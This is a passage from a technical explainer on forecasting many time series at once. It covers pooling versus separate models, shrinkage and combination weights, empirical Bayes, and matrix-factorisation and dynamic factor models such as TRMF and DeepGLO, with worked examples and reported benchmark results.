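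Pooling therefore beats separate models on average when $D<h/T$, or equivalently when $T<h/D$. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean, so $h=2$. If the intercepts and slopes each vary independently across series with a variance of 0.025, then $D=0.05$, and pooling does better on average when each series has fewer than $2/0.05=40$ observations.

| Observations per series | Added by separate models | Added by pooling | Best weight on separate forecast | Added by best combination |
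|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

All of these numbers are in addition to a noise variance of 1, which no method can remove. With 20 observations, pooling halves the avoidable error from 0.10 to 0.05, but the total error falls only 4.5%, from 1.10 to 1.05. A small percentage improvement in this literature can therefore be a large share of the possible improvement.

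The break-even point also depends on which coefficients differ. If only the intercepts vary, with a variance of 0.05, the break-even point is 20 observations when the predictor is at its mean and 100 when it is two standard deviations away. If only the slopes vary, with the same variance, pooling adds no error at the mean, and the break-even point is 25 observations at two standard deviations. The better method can therefore differ between forecasts from the same dataset.

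### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster doesn't have to choose. Put a weight $\omega$ on the separate forecast and $1-\omega$ on the pooled one. If the errors in the two sets of coefficients are unrelated, the combination adds

$$\omega^2\,\frac{h}{T}+(1-\omega)^2D$$

to the noise variance, and the weight that minimises this is

$$\omega^*=\frac{D}{D+h/T}$$

This is the same shrinkage weight as before, with $D$ in place of the variance between stores and $h$ in place of the weekly noise. The weight is 1/3 at 20 observations and about 0.83 at 200. Combining helps most near the break-even point, where it halves the added error of either method. Far from that point, one forecast is much better than the other, so mixing in the worse one helps little.

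The simple formula requires strictly exogenous predictors, meaning predictors that past shocks don't affect. A holiday calendar qualifies. Last week's sales do not, because last week's shock is part of them, and most forecasting models use lagged values. The general formula has an extra term for the connection between the two forecasts' errors:

$$\omega^*=\frac{D-\psi/T}{D+h/T-2\psi/T}$$

The term $\psi$ arises because least squares estimates of a lag coefficient are slightly biased in short samples. Pesaran and colleagues estimate this bias by splitting each history in two. If the bias is about $b/T$ with the full history, it is about $2b/T$ with half the history, so the average of the two half-history estimates differs from the full-history estimate by roughly $b/T$.

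Lagged values also change what the pooled model estimates, because series that vary more have more influence on the pooled coefficient. Suppose two stores have independent shocks of variance 1, and their sales depend on last week's sales with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. Their sales have variances of 1.04 and 2.78, so the pooled coefficient is about 0.64, above the average of 0.5. This is the best single coefficient for average squared error. It adds 0.14 compared with using each store's own coefficient, while 0.5 would add 0.17. But the increase is larger at the less variable store, at 0.20 compared with 0.07 at the other.

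In practice the forecaster has to estimate $D$, $h$ and $\psi$. Weights estimated from one short series would be very noisy, so the main version of the method uses a single weight for all series and estimates it from the whole panel. $D$ is the hardest to estimate. The natural estimate is the average squared gap between the pooled and separate forecasts, but estimation error in the separate models widens that gap. In the example with 20 observations, the gap would average about 0.15 when the true $D$ is 0.05, and the weight on the separate forecast would come out near 0.6 when it should be 1/3. Pesaran and colleagues show that the error in their estimate of $D$ shrinks as histories lengthen, but that result offers little assurance when each series has only 20 observations.

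Equal weights avoid the estimation problem. In the example, a plain average of the two forecasts beats both for any history between about 14 and 119 observations. It is a poor choice only when one method is far better than the other.

### Empirical Bayes for a whole regression

A combination mixes two finished forecasts. Empirical Bayes mixes the coefficients. Pesaran and colleagues use an estimator from 1999 that extends the shrinkage formula from a single mean to a whole regression. The forecaster first fits each series separately, then averages the estimated coefficients to get $\bar\theta$ and measures their spread $\hat\Omega$ across series. The final coefficients for series $i$ are

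$$\hat\theta_i^{EB}=W_i\,\hat\theta_i+(I-W_i)\,\bar\theta,\qquad W_i=\left(I+\frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{T}\,Q_i^{-1}\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $Q_i$ is the average of $w_{i,t}w_{i,t}'$ over the series' history. The product $\hat\sigma_i^2Q_i^{-1}/T$ measures how uncertain the separate estimates are, as $\sigma^2/n$ did for a single mean. Because the weight is a matrix, evidence about one coefficient can also shift another. If stores with high sales tend to respond weakly to discounts, for instance, a store's level affects its estimated discount effect.

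These weights do not depend on the predictors' values in the forecast period. The single combination weight does, but it is the same for all series. A third version uses a separate combination weight for each series, so it accounts for both the predictors' values and the differences between series.

The estimator computes $\hat\Omega$ from the raw spread of the separate estimates, without subtracting the part due to noise, so it pools too little when histories are short. In the earlier example of 20 stores with four weeks of data, it would give each store's own average a weight of two thirds, when the right weight is one half. However, it will not collapse into complete pooling.

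### Simulated panels

Pesaran and colleagues simulated panels of 100 series in which each value depends on the previous one and on one other predictor. The table gives each method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of separate models, for forecasts made when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means. "Shared slopes" gives each series its own intercept but uses the same slopes for all, which economists call fixed effects. The combination is the one with a common weight.

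| Differences in slopes | Observations | Pooled | Shared slopes | Empirical Bayes | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| None | 100 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | 20 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Large | 20 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Large | 100 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling does worse than separate models at 100 observations even when the slopes are identical, because the intercepts differ in every row. "Large" means that the coefficient on the previous value ranges over an interval of width 1, so a shock fades almost at once in some series and lasts a long time in others. Pooling these series raises the error by 57% when each has 100 observations. Empirical Bayes and the combination gain slightly less than pooling where pooling is ideal, but they are no worse than separate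 models in any of these cases.

Raising the number of series from 100 to 1,000 changed the results very little, because 100 independent series already give precise pooled coefficients. The remaining error comes from heterogeneity among the series, which adding more series does not reduce.

As the theory predicts, averaging the pooled and separate forecasts with equal weights worked less well when slopes differed greatly and there were 100 observations. The error was then 11% higher than that of separate models.

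### House prices and consumer prices

The first application forecasts quarterly growth in inflation-adjusted house prices for 362 US metropolitan areas, one quarter ahead. The predictors are last quarter's growth in the area itself, in other areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. The second application forecasts monthly inflation in 187 categories of the US consumer price index. Its predictors are the category's own inflation one, two and twelve months earlier, a common factor extracted from all the categories, and two interest-rate measures.

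Both applications fit the models to a window of the latest 60 observations, then move the window forward and repeat. This produces 128 forecasts per area, from 1991 to 2023, and up to 599 per price category, from 1973 to 2022. For the break-even point, $T$ is therefore the window length of 60, however far back the records go.

In the table, "error" is the average squared error relative to separate models, "wins" is the share of series for which the method beat the separate model, and "worst" is the share for which it came last among the eight methods.

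| | House prices: error | Wins | Worst | Consumer prices: error | Wins | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | – | 57% | 1.00 | – | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 16% | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Shared slopes | 0.94 | 59% | 25% | 0.88 | 51% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |
| Combination, one weight | 0.92 | 94% | 0% | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, own weights | 0.92 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.90 | 97% | 0% |

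For house prices, pooling cut the average squared error by 8% and empirical Bayes cut it by 10%. For consumer prices, pooling had a slightly lower average error than empirical Bayes, so a forecaster who looked only at averages would choose pooling, even though it did worse than separate models in most categories.

The ranking of methods also depended on the values of the predictors. In periods when the separate model's forecast was close to its average over the window, Pesaran and colleagues found that pooling had a 16% higher error than separate models for house prices and a 1% higher error for consumer prices. This fits the formula for $h$, since errors in the separate estimates affect the forecast least near the mean, while differences in intercepts matter just as much there. Empirical Bayes still had a lower average error than separate models in those periods, by 4% and 1%, but it was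 the worst method for 7% of the price categories, although it was never the worst when all forecasts were counted together.

Giving the pooled and separate forecasts equal weight worked surprisingly well. For house prices, it cut the error by 12%, more than any method in the table. One likely reason is that the estimated weights favour the separate forecasts too much, as in the example above.

The accuracy of a fully Bayesian hierarchical model depended on its prior for the spread of the coefficients. For house prices, the model reduced error by 9%, 6% or 2% under three priors meant to be only weakly informative. The loosest prior had a scale of 100 for the variance of each coefficient. Even with 362 areas in the data, a prior of that form adds about 1.4 to the estimated variance of every coefficient, which is very large for coefficients on past growth that mostly lie between −1 and 1. The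 model then hardly pools the areas, so a vague prior on the spread in effect strongly favours separate models.

### Who gains and who loses

Pooling lowered the average error for consumer prices by 12% but raised the error in 56% of the categories. It was the best of the eight methods for 20% of the categories and the worst for 40%. This can happen when large errors in a few categories dominate the average. Suppose one volatile category has a squared error of 100 and nine quiet ones have 1 each. If pooling lowers the first to 85 and raises each of the others to 1.2, the average falls by 12% even though the error rises in nine of the ten categories.

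Pooling may be more likely to hurt series with little noise. It helps series $i$ only if the squared gap $(w'\eta_i)^2$ is smaller than the series' estimation error, $h_i/T$. A series with little noise has a small $h_i$, so even a slight difference from the group is enough to make pooling harmful. Such series also have little influence on the shared coefficients in the pooled regression if their predictors vary little. Pesaran and colleagues don't report results by volatility, so this explanation is plausible but untested for their price data.

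Tests on individual series show that the losses were not just chance. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two methods' errors differ by more than random variation would explain. For consumer prices, pooling was significantly better than separate models in 35 categories and significantly worse in 60, while empirical Bayes was significantly better in 134 and significantly worse in none. Pooling did better on house prices, where it was significantly better in 60 areas and significantly worse in 6. Empirical Bayes again did far better than pooling, with significantly better results in 209 areas and significantly worse results in 2.

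The break-even example shows why partial pooling spreads its gains so widely. Suppose all series are equally noisy and their gaps follow a normal distribution with variance $D=0.05$. The shares of series with a lower expected error than under separate models are then:

| Observations per series | Gain from pooling | Gain from best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 95% |
| 40 | 68% | 92% |
| 200 | 35% | 86% |

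At 40 observations, pooling and separate models have the same average error. Pooling is more accurate for two thirds of the series, but the rest lose more per series than those gain. For a series whose gap is two standard deviations, pooling adds 0.20 to the squared error and a separate model adds 0.05. The combination adds 0.0625, which is only slightly worse than the separate model.

A retailer that cares only about total squared error can reasonably accept that pooling makes the forecasts for some series worse. Someone responsible for a single category, or for a service that has to work tolerably in every area, has good reason to prefer empirical Bayes or a combination, even if its average error is a little higher.

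### When every history is very short

With 60 observations, a separate regression is noisy but usable. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, consider panels with many series and very short histories, where the separate estimates stay unreliable however many series there are. They also shrink, but they let the data determine the shape of the distribution of coefficients as well as its centre and spread. Their starting point is Tweedie's formula. For a single parameter whose own estimate $\hat\theta_i$ has normal errors with variance $v$, it reads

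$$E(\theta_i\mid\hat\theta_i)=\hat\theta_i+v\,\frac{d}{d\hat\theta_i}\log p(\hat\theta_i)$$

where $p$ is the density of the estimates across all series. The estimate moves uphill, towards values that are more common in the group. If $p$ is normal, the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage towards the mean.

Tweedie's formula and a single normal prior give different results when the group has several centres. In the earlier example of coastal and inland stores, a single normal prior moved a coastal store's average of 56 in the wrong direction. Tweedie's formula, applied to the two-peaked density of store averages, moves it up to 59.2, almost as far as a prior for coastal stores alone would, without using any information about which stores are on the coast. However, the forecaster needs many series to estimate the slope of the density.

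Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of series grows, the ratio of their predictor's risk to that of a predictor using the true distribution of the coefficients approaches one. The combination weights of Pesaran and colleagues also need longer histories, though the histories can grow much more slowly than the number of series. Liu and colleagues also allow a series' coefficients to be related to its starting conditions. They apply their method to the revenues of bank holding companies, including forecasts for a severe downturn of the kind regulators use in stress tests. The method is most attractive for thousands of series with a handful of observations each. For a few dozen series, a normal prior needs much less data.

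### Shocks that hit every series

The break-even formula assumes that the pooled coefficients have almost no estimation error, which is reasonable only if errors in different series average out. Pesaran and colleagues prove their results for independent series. They note that weak dependence would be enough, possibly after allowing for common factors, but they do not cover strong dependence.

When series are strongly dependent, a large panel contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose the shocks at any two of 100 stores have a correlation of 0.3 and the predictors also move together. The pooled coefficients are then about as precise as estimates from three independent stores. Pooling adds roughly $D+0.3\,h/T$ to the noise variance instead of $D$, so in the example a separate model breaks even with pooling at 28 observations instead of 40.

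House prices and inflation both have common shocks. Regional and national averages absorb part of these shocks in the house-price models, and a common factor does so in the inflation models. The separate models also use these predictors, so the 8% and 12% reductions from pooling measure what shared coefficients add to models that already use other series' past movements.

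## How does matrix factorisation forecast many series at once?

Matrix factorisation relies on common shocks, which reduce the benefit of pooling coefficients. The forecaster estimates a few time patterns shared by the whole group, forecasts them, and uses those forecasts to predict every series.

### One pattern, three stores

Suppose the sales of three small stores all follow a single pattern (the numbers are invented):

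| | Loading | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factor | | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Store P | 10 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Store Q | 20 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 22 | 19.8 |
| Store R | 5 | 5 | ? | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.95 |

Each week has a factor value, each store has a loading, and a store's sales are the product of the two. Store R has no record for week 2. Its other three weeks fit a loading of 5, and the sales of P and Q give a week 2 factor of 1.2, so the missing value is $5\times1.2=6$.

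To forecast week 5, we need a model of how the factor changes from week to week. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, the factor's forecast is $0.9\times1.1=0.99$. Multiplying this by the loadings gives sales forecasts of 9.9, 19.8 and 4.95. The factor model would be no larger with 3,000 stores than with three.

Real groups usually need more than one factor. One might follow summer weather and another Christmas shopping, and a beach store would have a high loading on the first and a low one on the second. With $N$ series, $T$ weeks and $k$ factors,

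$$Y\approx FX,\qquad y_{i,t}\approx f_i'x_t=\sum_{r=1}^{k}f_{i,r}\,x_{r,t}$$

where $F$ holds the loadings, with one row per series, and $X$ holds the factors, with one column per week. The number of factors $k$ is the rank.

A low rank greatly reduces the number of parameters. A table of 100 stores and 156 weeks has 15,600 cells, but three factors describe it with $3\times(100+156)=768$ numbers. An alternative is a vector autoregression, which predicts every series from the recent values of all the series. With 100 series and one lag, it has 10,000 coefficients. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) has 100 quarterly US series and only 100 quarters of training data, too few to estimate the coefficients directly, so it applies a low rank to the coefficients. A coefficient matrix of rank three needs about 600 numbers.

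### Why ordinary factorisation cannot forecast

The standard way to find $F$ and $X$ comes from recommender systems, which use it to predict how a customer would rate a film. It minimises

$$\sum_{(i,t)\in\Omega}(y_{i,t}-f_i'x_t)^2+\lambda_f\|F\|^2+\lambda_x\|X\|^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of observed cells, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The last two terms penalise large values, which reduces overfitting.

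The formula does not depend on the order of the columns, so shuffling the weeks would give the same loadings and the same factor values in shuffled order. That is harmless for films, which have no natural order, but it leaves the method with no basis for a forecast. Week 5 has no observed cells, so its factor value appears only in the penalty, which is smallest when that value is zero. The method therefore forecasts zero sales at every store, or each store's mean sales if the forecaster subtracted the means beforehand.

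Earlier temporal methods added a penalty on changes in the factor, such as $\sum_l w_l\sum_t(x_t-x_{t-l})^2$, which keeps values $l$ weeks apart close together. Yu, Rao and Dhillon (2015), in *High-dimensional Time Series Prediction with Missing Values*, point out that the weights can't be negative, so the penalty can't represent a pattern in which high weeks tend to follow low ones. They also point out that the weights can't be learned from the data. Any positive weight increases the penalty, so the best weights are all zero, and if the forecaster forces them to sum to one, a single lag gets all the weight.

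### Making the factors predictable

Yu and colleagues instead penalise the errors made in predicting each factor from its own past. Their method, temporal regularised matrix factorisation (TRMF), minimises

$$\sum_{(i,t)\in\Omega}(y_{i,t}-f_i'x_t)^2+\lambda_f\|F\|^2+\lambda_x\sum_{r=1}^{k}\mathcal T(x_r)+\lambda_w\|W\|^2$$

$$\mathcal T(x_r)=\frac12\sum_{t>L}\Big(x_{r,t}-\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}w_{r,l}\,x_{r,t-l}\Big)^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\|x_r\|^2$$

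The first term measures how well the factors and loadings reproduce the observed cells. The sum leaves out missing cells, so the forecaster doesn't have to fill them in first.

The second term keeps the loadings small. Without it, the optimiser could multiply every loading by 10 and divide every factor value by 10, which would leave the fit unchanged but make the temporal penalty 100 times smaller. It could repeat this until the penalty had no effect.

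The third term is the temporal penalty. Each factor follows an autoregression with weights $w_{r,l}$ on a chosen set of lags $\mathcal L$, the longest being $L$, and the penalty is the sum of the autoregression's squared prediction errors. For weekly data with a yearly season, the lags might be 1, 2, 3, 51, 52 and 53. The small term in $\eta$ keeps the factor values from growing too large. The fourth term does the same for the autoregressive weights, which the method estimates along with everything else.

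Each factor depends only on its own past, which keeps the number of weights down. Yu and colleagues use 48 lags in their tests on hourly data. With 40 factors, that requires 1,920 weights, whereas letting each factor depend on the past of all 40 would require 76,800. The series can still move together because they share the factors.

### Alternating updates

Minimising over everything at once is hard because the loadings multiply the factors. If two of the three sets of unknowns are held fixed, however, the third is an ordinary least squares problem with a penalty. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

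1. With the factors fixed, regress each series on them to get its loadings.
2. With the loadings and weights fixed, solve for all the factor values together.
3. With the factors fixed, regress each factor on its own lags to get its weights.

No step can increase the objective, so the process converges. It may not reach the best solution, and different starting values can lead to different factors.

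The second step combines two kinds of evidence. Suppose store R reports sales of 7 for week 5 before P and Q report theirs. That figure alone implies a factor value of $7/5=1.4$, while the autoregression predicted 0.99. With $\lambda_x=50$, and ignoring the small $\eta$ term, the new value minimises

$$(7-5x)^2+25\,(x-0.99)^2$$

The solution is 1.195, halfway between the two, and the estimates for P and Q in week 5 rise to about 12 and 24. If all three stores had reported, their sales would have had 95% of the weight and the autoregression 5%. This is shrinkage again, but across time, because the factor's estimate moves towards the value predicted from its past. It moves less when more stores have reported.

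The autoregression in the example has no constant, so its forecasts drift to zero. Ten weeks after week 4, the predicted factor is $1.1\times0.9^{10}=0.38$, which would put sales at store P at 3.8. If the forecaster subtracts each series' mean first, the forecasts drift towards the mean, which is reasonable unless the series have a trend. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonstationary Temporal Matrix Factorization for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, handle trends and strong seasons by modelling the differences between factor values instead of their levels. They also let each factor depend on past values of the other factors. On sparse Uber data on city driving speeds, their method was more accurate than the alternatives they tested.

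### The older tradition in economics

Economists had been using nearly the same model for decades. A dynamic factor model consists of two equations:

$$y_t=\Lambda f_t+e_t,\qquad f_t=A_1f_{t-1}+\dots+A_pf_{t-p}+u_t$$

In this notation $\Lambda$ is the matrix of loadings and $f_t$ contains the factors, whereas in TRMF the letter F denotes the loadings. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes this model as the basis of modern nowcasting systems, which combine hundreds of monthly and more frequent indicators to estimate current GDP before the official figure is published. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) develops a nonlinear version for 105 quarterly US series and calls the linear model a workhorse of forecasting in policy institutions.

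A dynamic factor model differs from TRMF mainly in being a full probability model. Each series has its own noise variance, so noisy series have less influence on the factors, while TRMF gives every cell the same weight. Estimation usually relies on the Kalman filter, which predicts the factors one period ahead and then corrects the prediction with the new observations, much as in the week 5 calculation. The filter also calculates how uncertain the factors are, which gives forecast intervals. TRMF produces only point forecasts, although Bayesian versions also give forecast distributions.

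Yu and colleagues designed TRMF largely for speed. The computation required by the standard form of the Kalman filter grows with the square of the number of series, and the R package they tried failed at 32 series. That limit came more from the software than from the model. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) fit a dynamic factor model to about 126 monthly US series and refit it with each monthly data release.

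Economists also have a second way to use factors. Carriero and colleagues extract them by principal components, which finds the combinations of series that account for the most variation, and then add them as predictors to a separate regression for each series:

$$y_{i,t+h}=\alpha_i+\beta_i\,y_{i,t}+\gamma_i'f_t+e_{i,t+h}$$

The term $\beta_iy_{i,t}$ helps account for changes in a series that the factors miss, since factors never explain everything. Suppose a new car park has raised sales at store R by 20% for the past eight weeks. A loading estimated from three years of data barely changes, so TRMF soon forecasts sales near their old level. A regression that includes the store's latest sales captures part of the increase.

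A forecaster can also model what the factors leave unexplained. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025) tests two ways to do this on monthly US industrial production from 2000 to 2019. A model that allowed links only within an estimated network of variables had a lower mean squared error than the factors alone. A sparse vector autoregression, which sets most coefficients to zero, did not improve on the factors. The unexplained part can therefore contain useful information, but it is hard to detect with more than 100 variables.

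### The first results for TRMF

Yu and colleagues tested TRMF on hourly electricity use by 370 customers, hourly occupancy of 963 freeway lanes near San Francisco, and weekly sales of two sets of Walmart products over 187 weeks. They forecast the electricity and traffic series 24 hours ahead and the sales six weeks ahead. Each score is a normalised deviation, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. A score of 0.185 means that the absolute errors add up to 18.5% of the sum of the actual values.

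| | TRMF | Factorise, then fit one lag | Factorise with a smoothness penalty | One-lag autoregression | Dynamic linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.255 | 0.257 | 0.349 | 0.219 | 0.435 |
| Traffic | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.275 | 0.639 |
| Walmart, 1,350 products | 0.533 | – | 0.540 | – | 0.602 |
| Walmart, 1,582 products | 0.432 | – | 0.446 | – | 0.453 |

TRMF had the lowest error on three of the four datasets. On the electricity dataset, the simple autoregression did better by this measure, although TRMF had a slightly lower error on a measure based on squared errors (1.397 against 1.439).

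Much of the large gain on traffic probably comes from the choice of lags. Traffic has strong daily and weekly cycles, and TRMF could use values from the same hour a day and a week earlier, while the one-lag autoregression used only the previous hour. A constant forecast equal to the average scored 0.560, better than both the smoothness penalty and the dynamic linear model. An autoregression with the same lags as TRMF would have been a fairer comparison.

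The Walmart results are better evidence for factorisation itself, because 55.3% of the cells in the first set and 49.3% in the second were missing. The two methods with no Walmart scores in the table cannot handle missing values. But the older smoothness penalty came within 0.007 and 0.014 of TRMF on these sets, so the learned autoregression added little accuracy in absolute terms.

Some of these cells were missing because a product was out of stock, which tends to happen when demand is high. Factorisation can partly correct for this if similar products stayed in stock, since their sales reveal the common pattern. But it can't recover a surge in demand that was unique to one product. Neural networks need another way to handle gaps. *CoIFNet* (2025), for example, gives its network a second table that marks which cells were observed, to distinguish true zeros from missing values.

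The temporal penalty had a clearer benefit in filling gaps in past data. With only 20% of the traffic cells observed, TRMF had a normalised deviation of 0.190 on the hidden cells, compared with 0.310 for ordinary factorisation. With half the electricity cells observed, the dynamic linear model did better than TRMF (0.158 against 0.223).

All of these scores are probably too good. Yu and colleagues tried several ranks and penalty strengths for each method and reported the best result, without describing a separate period for choosing the settings. This favours methods with more settings to try, and TRMF has more of them than a one-lag autoregression does.

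### How many factors?

Adding a factor always improves the fit to past data, so the fit alone can't determine the rank. Economists often use an information criterion by Bai and Ng, which charges a price for each factor. One version picks the $k$ that minimises

$$\log V(k)+k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\log\frac{NT}{N+T}$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared error of the fit with $k$ factors. With 100 stores and 156 weeks, the price is 0.067 per factor, so a new factor must reduce the average squared error by at least 6.5%.

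*Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (2025) obtains seven factors with all three versions of the criterion on a standard set of more than 100 monthly US series. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* uses eight on an edition of the same data, as the dataset's creators advise. Carriero and colleagues allow up to eight when forecasting, but at most three when using the model to simulate data.

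The criterion selects factors that explain the past, which aren't always useful for forecasting. For instance, it can include a factor for a one-week heatwave. Comparing ranks by their forecasts for a held-out period is more direct. *Towards forecast techniques for business analysts of large commercial data sets* (Rivera, Nazarov and Burnaev, 2020) reports such a comparison for TRMF on commercial sales. Ten factors with three lags gave the lowest error, 0.302. Raising the number of factors to 100 increased the error only to 0.313, while raising the number of lags to 12 increased it to 0.336.

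The rank may matter far more in other data. In *Think Globally, Act Locally*, Sen, Yu and Dhillon (2019) reran TRMF on the electricity data with 60 factors, instead of the 20 and 40 tried in the original tests. They also changed other settings and refitted the model before each forecast. The error was about 0.105, less than half the original 0.255 and well below the 0.219 of the one-lag autoregression in the first test. The set-ups differed slightly, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that TRMF originally did worse than the autoregression on electricity because of poor settings.

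### Scale and rotation

Because the method minimises squared errors, large series dominate the factors. Sales at store Q are four times those at R, so a 10% miss at Q adds 16 times as much to the objective as a 10% miss at R. Forecasters often standardise each series first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation or a measure less sensitive to outliers. Sen and colleagues found that standardising lowered TRMF's error on traffic from 0.210 to 0.159 but made almost no difference on electricity. For a neural version of the factor model, it raised the error on traffic from 0.226 to 0.336. Standardising can help or hurt because it gives small series more influence on the factors, while the normalised deviation still depends mostly on the large ones.

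The data also don't determine the factors uniquely. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$FX=(FA)(A^{-1}X)$$

so very different loadings and factors can describe the same table equally well. Suppose the true factors are a summer pattern $a$ and a Christmas pattern $b$, with loadings $p$ and $q$. The factors $a+b$ and $a-b$, with loadings $(p+q)/2$ and $(p-q)/2$, give the same sales in every cell. An analyst who labels an estimated factor "summer demand" is therefore relying on more than the fit. Principal components settles the matter by convention, making the factors uncorrelated and ordering them by how much variation they explain.

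The choice of factors affects forecasts in TRMF because each factor depends only on its own past values. It wouldn't if every factor could depend on the past of all the others. For example, if $a$ has a coefficient of 0.9 on its previous value and $b$ has one of 0.2, the next value of $a+b$ is $0.9a+0.2b$ on average, which the past of $a+b$ alone doesn't determine. The temporal penalty therefore favours factors that are each predictable from their own history, which removes some of the ambiguity.

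### Neural networks for the factors

TRMF predicts each factor with a linear formula. Sen and colleagues replace the formula with a temporal convolutional network. Each layer of this neural network combines past values at wider spacings than the layer before, so a few layers cover a long history. Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the factors and loadings while the network stays fixed, and the second fits the network to the new factors.

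Sen and colleagues then add a second network to correct for what the factors miss. For each series, it bases its prediction on the series' past, calendar features such as the hour of the day, and the factor model's forecast. They call this network local because it processes one series at a time, but they train it on all the series, so it is global in the sense used earlier. They named the combination DeepGLO.

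Nguyen and Quanz (2021), in *Temporal Latent Auto-Encoder*, make the factorisation nonlinear. In the linear model $Y=FX$, the loadings $F$ turn factors into series. If the equation holds exactly and the factors are not redundant, the pseudo-inverse $F^+$ turns the series back into factors, $X=F^+Y$. Nguyen and Quanz replace $F^+$ and $F$ with two neural networks that together form an autoencoder. The encoder compresses all the series at each time step into a few latent values, and the decoder expands those values back into the series. Between them, a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, predicts the next latent values. All three networks are trained together to reproduce the data and predict the next values.

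A nonlinear decoder can represent relationships that a weighted sum can't, such as sales that depend on the ratio of two products' prices. The autoencoder can also process new data without refitting. However, the encoder needs a value for every series at every step, so it can't skip missing cells as easily as TRMF can.

The table shows the normalised deviation of each method on electricity, traffic and daily views of 115,084 Wikipedia articles. For every method except the autoencoder, it gives the better of two results, one with standardised data and one without. DeepAR is a recurrent network that is trained on all the series and forecasts each one from its own past.

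| | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRMF | 0.104 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Factors with a neural network | 0.106 | 0.226 | 0.433 |
| Second network alone | 0.092 | 0.157 | 0.212 |
| DeepGLO, both combined | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.237 |
| DeepAR | 0.086 | 0.140 | 0.429 |
| Autoencoder | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.334 |

Replacing the linear formula with a neural network did not help on any of the three datasets. Nguyen and Quanz suspect this is because the training alternates between the factors and the network instead of adjusting them together. Sen and colleagues also gave TRMF an advantage by refitting it before every forecast period, while they trained the other models only once.

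Adding the factor forecasts to the second network lowered the error by 11% on electricity and 6% on traffic, but raised it by 12% on Wikipedia. Sen and colleagues divided each day's Wikipedia views by that day's total. This may be one reason for the higher error, because it removes much of the articles' shared movement before the factor model can use it.

The autoencoder did best on electricity and traffic, even without calendar features, but its lead isn't all due to nonlinearity. Nguyen and Quanz trained it to minimise absolute errors, which the normalised deviation also measures, whereas TRMF minimises squared errors. When they made the encoder and decoder linear, accuracy fell but remained better than DeepGLO's on the traffic data, so joint training and the choice of loss probably account for a good part of the gain. On Wikipedia, the autoencoder was less accurate than TRMF and much less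 accurate than the second network alone.

### Collections of short series

The electricity and traffic datasets have more than 10,000 observations per series. Business series are often much shorter, which makes their loadings hard to estimate. Thousands of series help to estimate the shared factors, but each series' loadings must be estimated from its own data. With 18 factors and 60 months of data, a series has little more than three observations per loading. Four weeks of sales from a store can't determine 18 loadings, and the penalty pulls most of them towards zero.

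Charotia, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Latent Space Forecasting for Large Collections of Short Time Series*, tried 18 factors on the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 forecasting competition, which come from fields as different as finance and demography. They trained on at most 60 months of each series and forecast the next 12. They scored each method by the average of two error ratios, where 1 equals the error of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Ordinary TRMF scored 0.95, while standard methods applied to each series separately scored between 0.92 and 1.25. On these short series with little in common, factorisation was competitive but no better than a good local method.

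Charotia and colleagues also replaced TRMF's autoregression. For each factor, they tried several forecasting methods and took the median forecast of the three that did best in cross-validation, which is practical with 18 factors to forecast instead of 48,000 series. They report a score of 0.58, which would be a very large improvement. But they list it under "latent series" and don't make clear whether they measured the errors on the original series or on the 18 factors, which are smoother and easier to forecast, so the score is not good evidence until that is settled.

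Rivera and colleagues used even shorter series, with seven weeks of sales at 5,000 outlets of a Mexican bakery company. In the final week, TRMF had about half the error of an ensemble of decision-tree models (0.28 against 0.57 on a rescaled percentage measure), but it had too little data to forecast the two weeks before that, and the computation took several days. On a manufacturer's sales of 850 products, TRMF was clearly the most accurate for the first two delivery dates. For the third, where the data were very sparse, its error was 0.81, well above the ensemble's 0.56.

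### Factor models against current methods

*Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (2025) uses a factor model to forecast what would happen with and without a treatment. It fits factors that follow an autoregression to outcomes of both kinds. For the stores, such a model could forecast next month's sales with and without a price cut.

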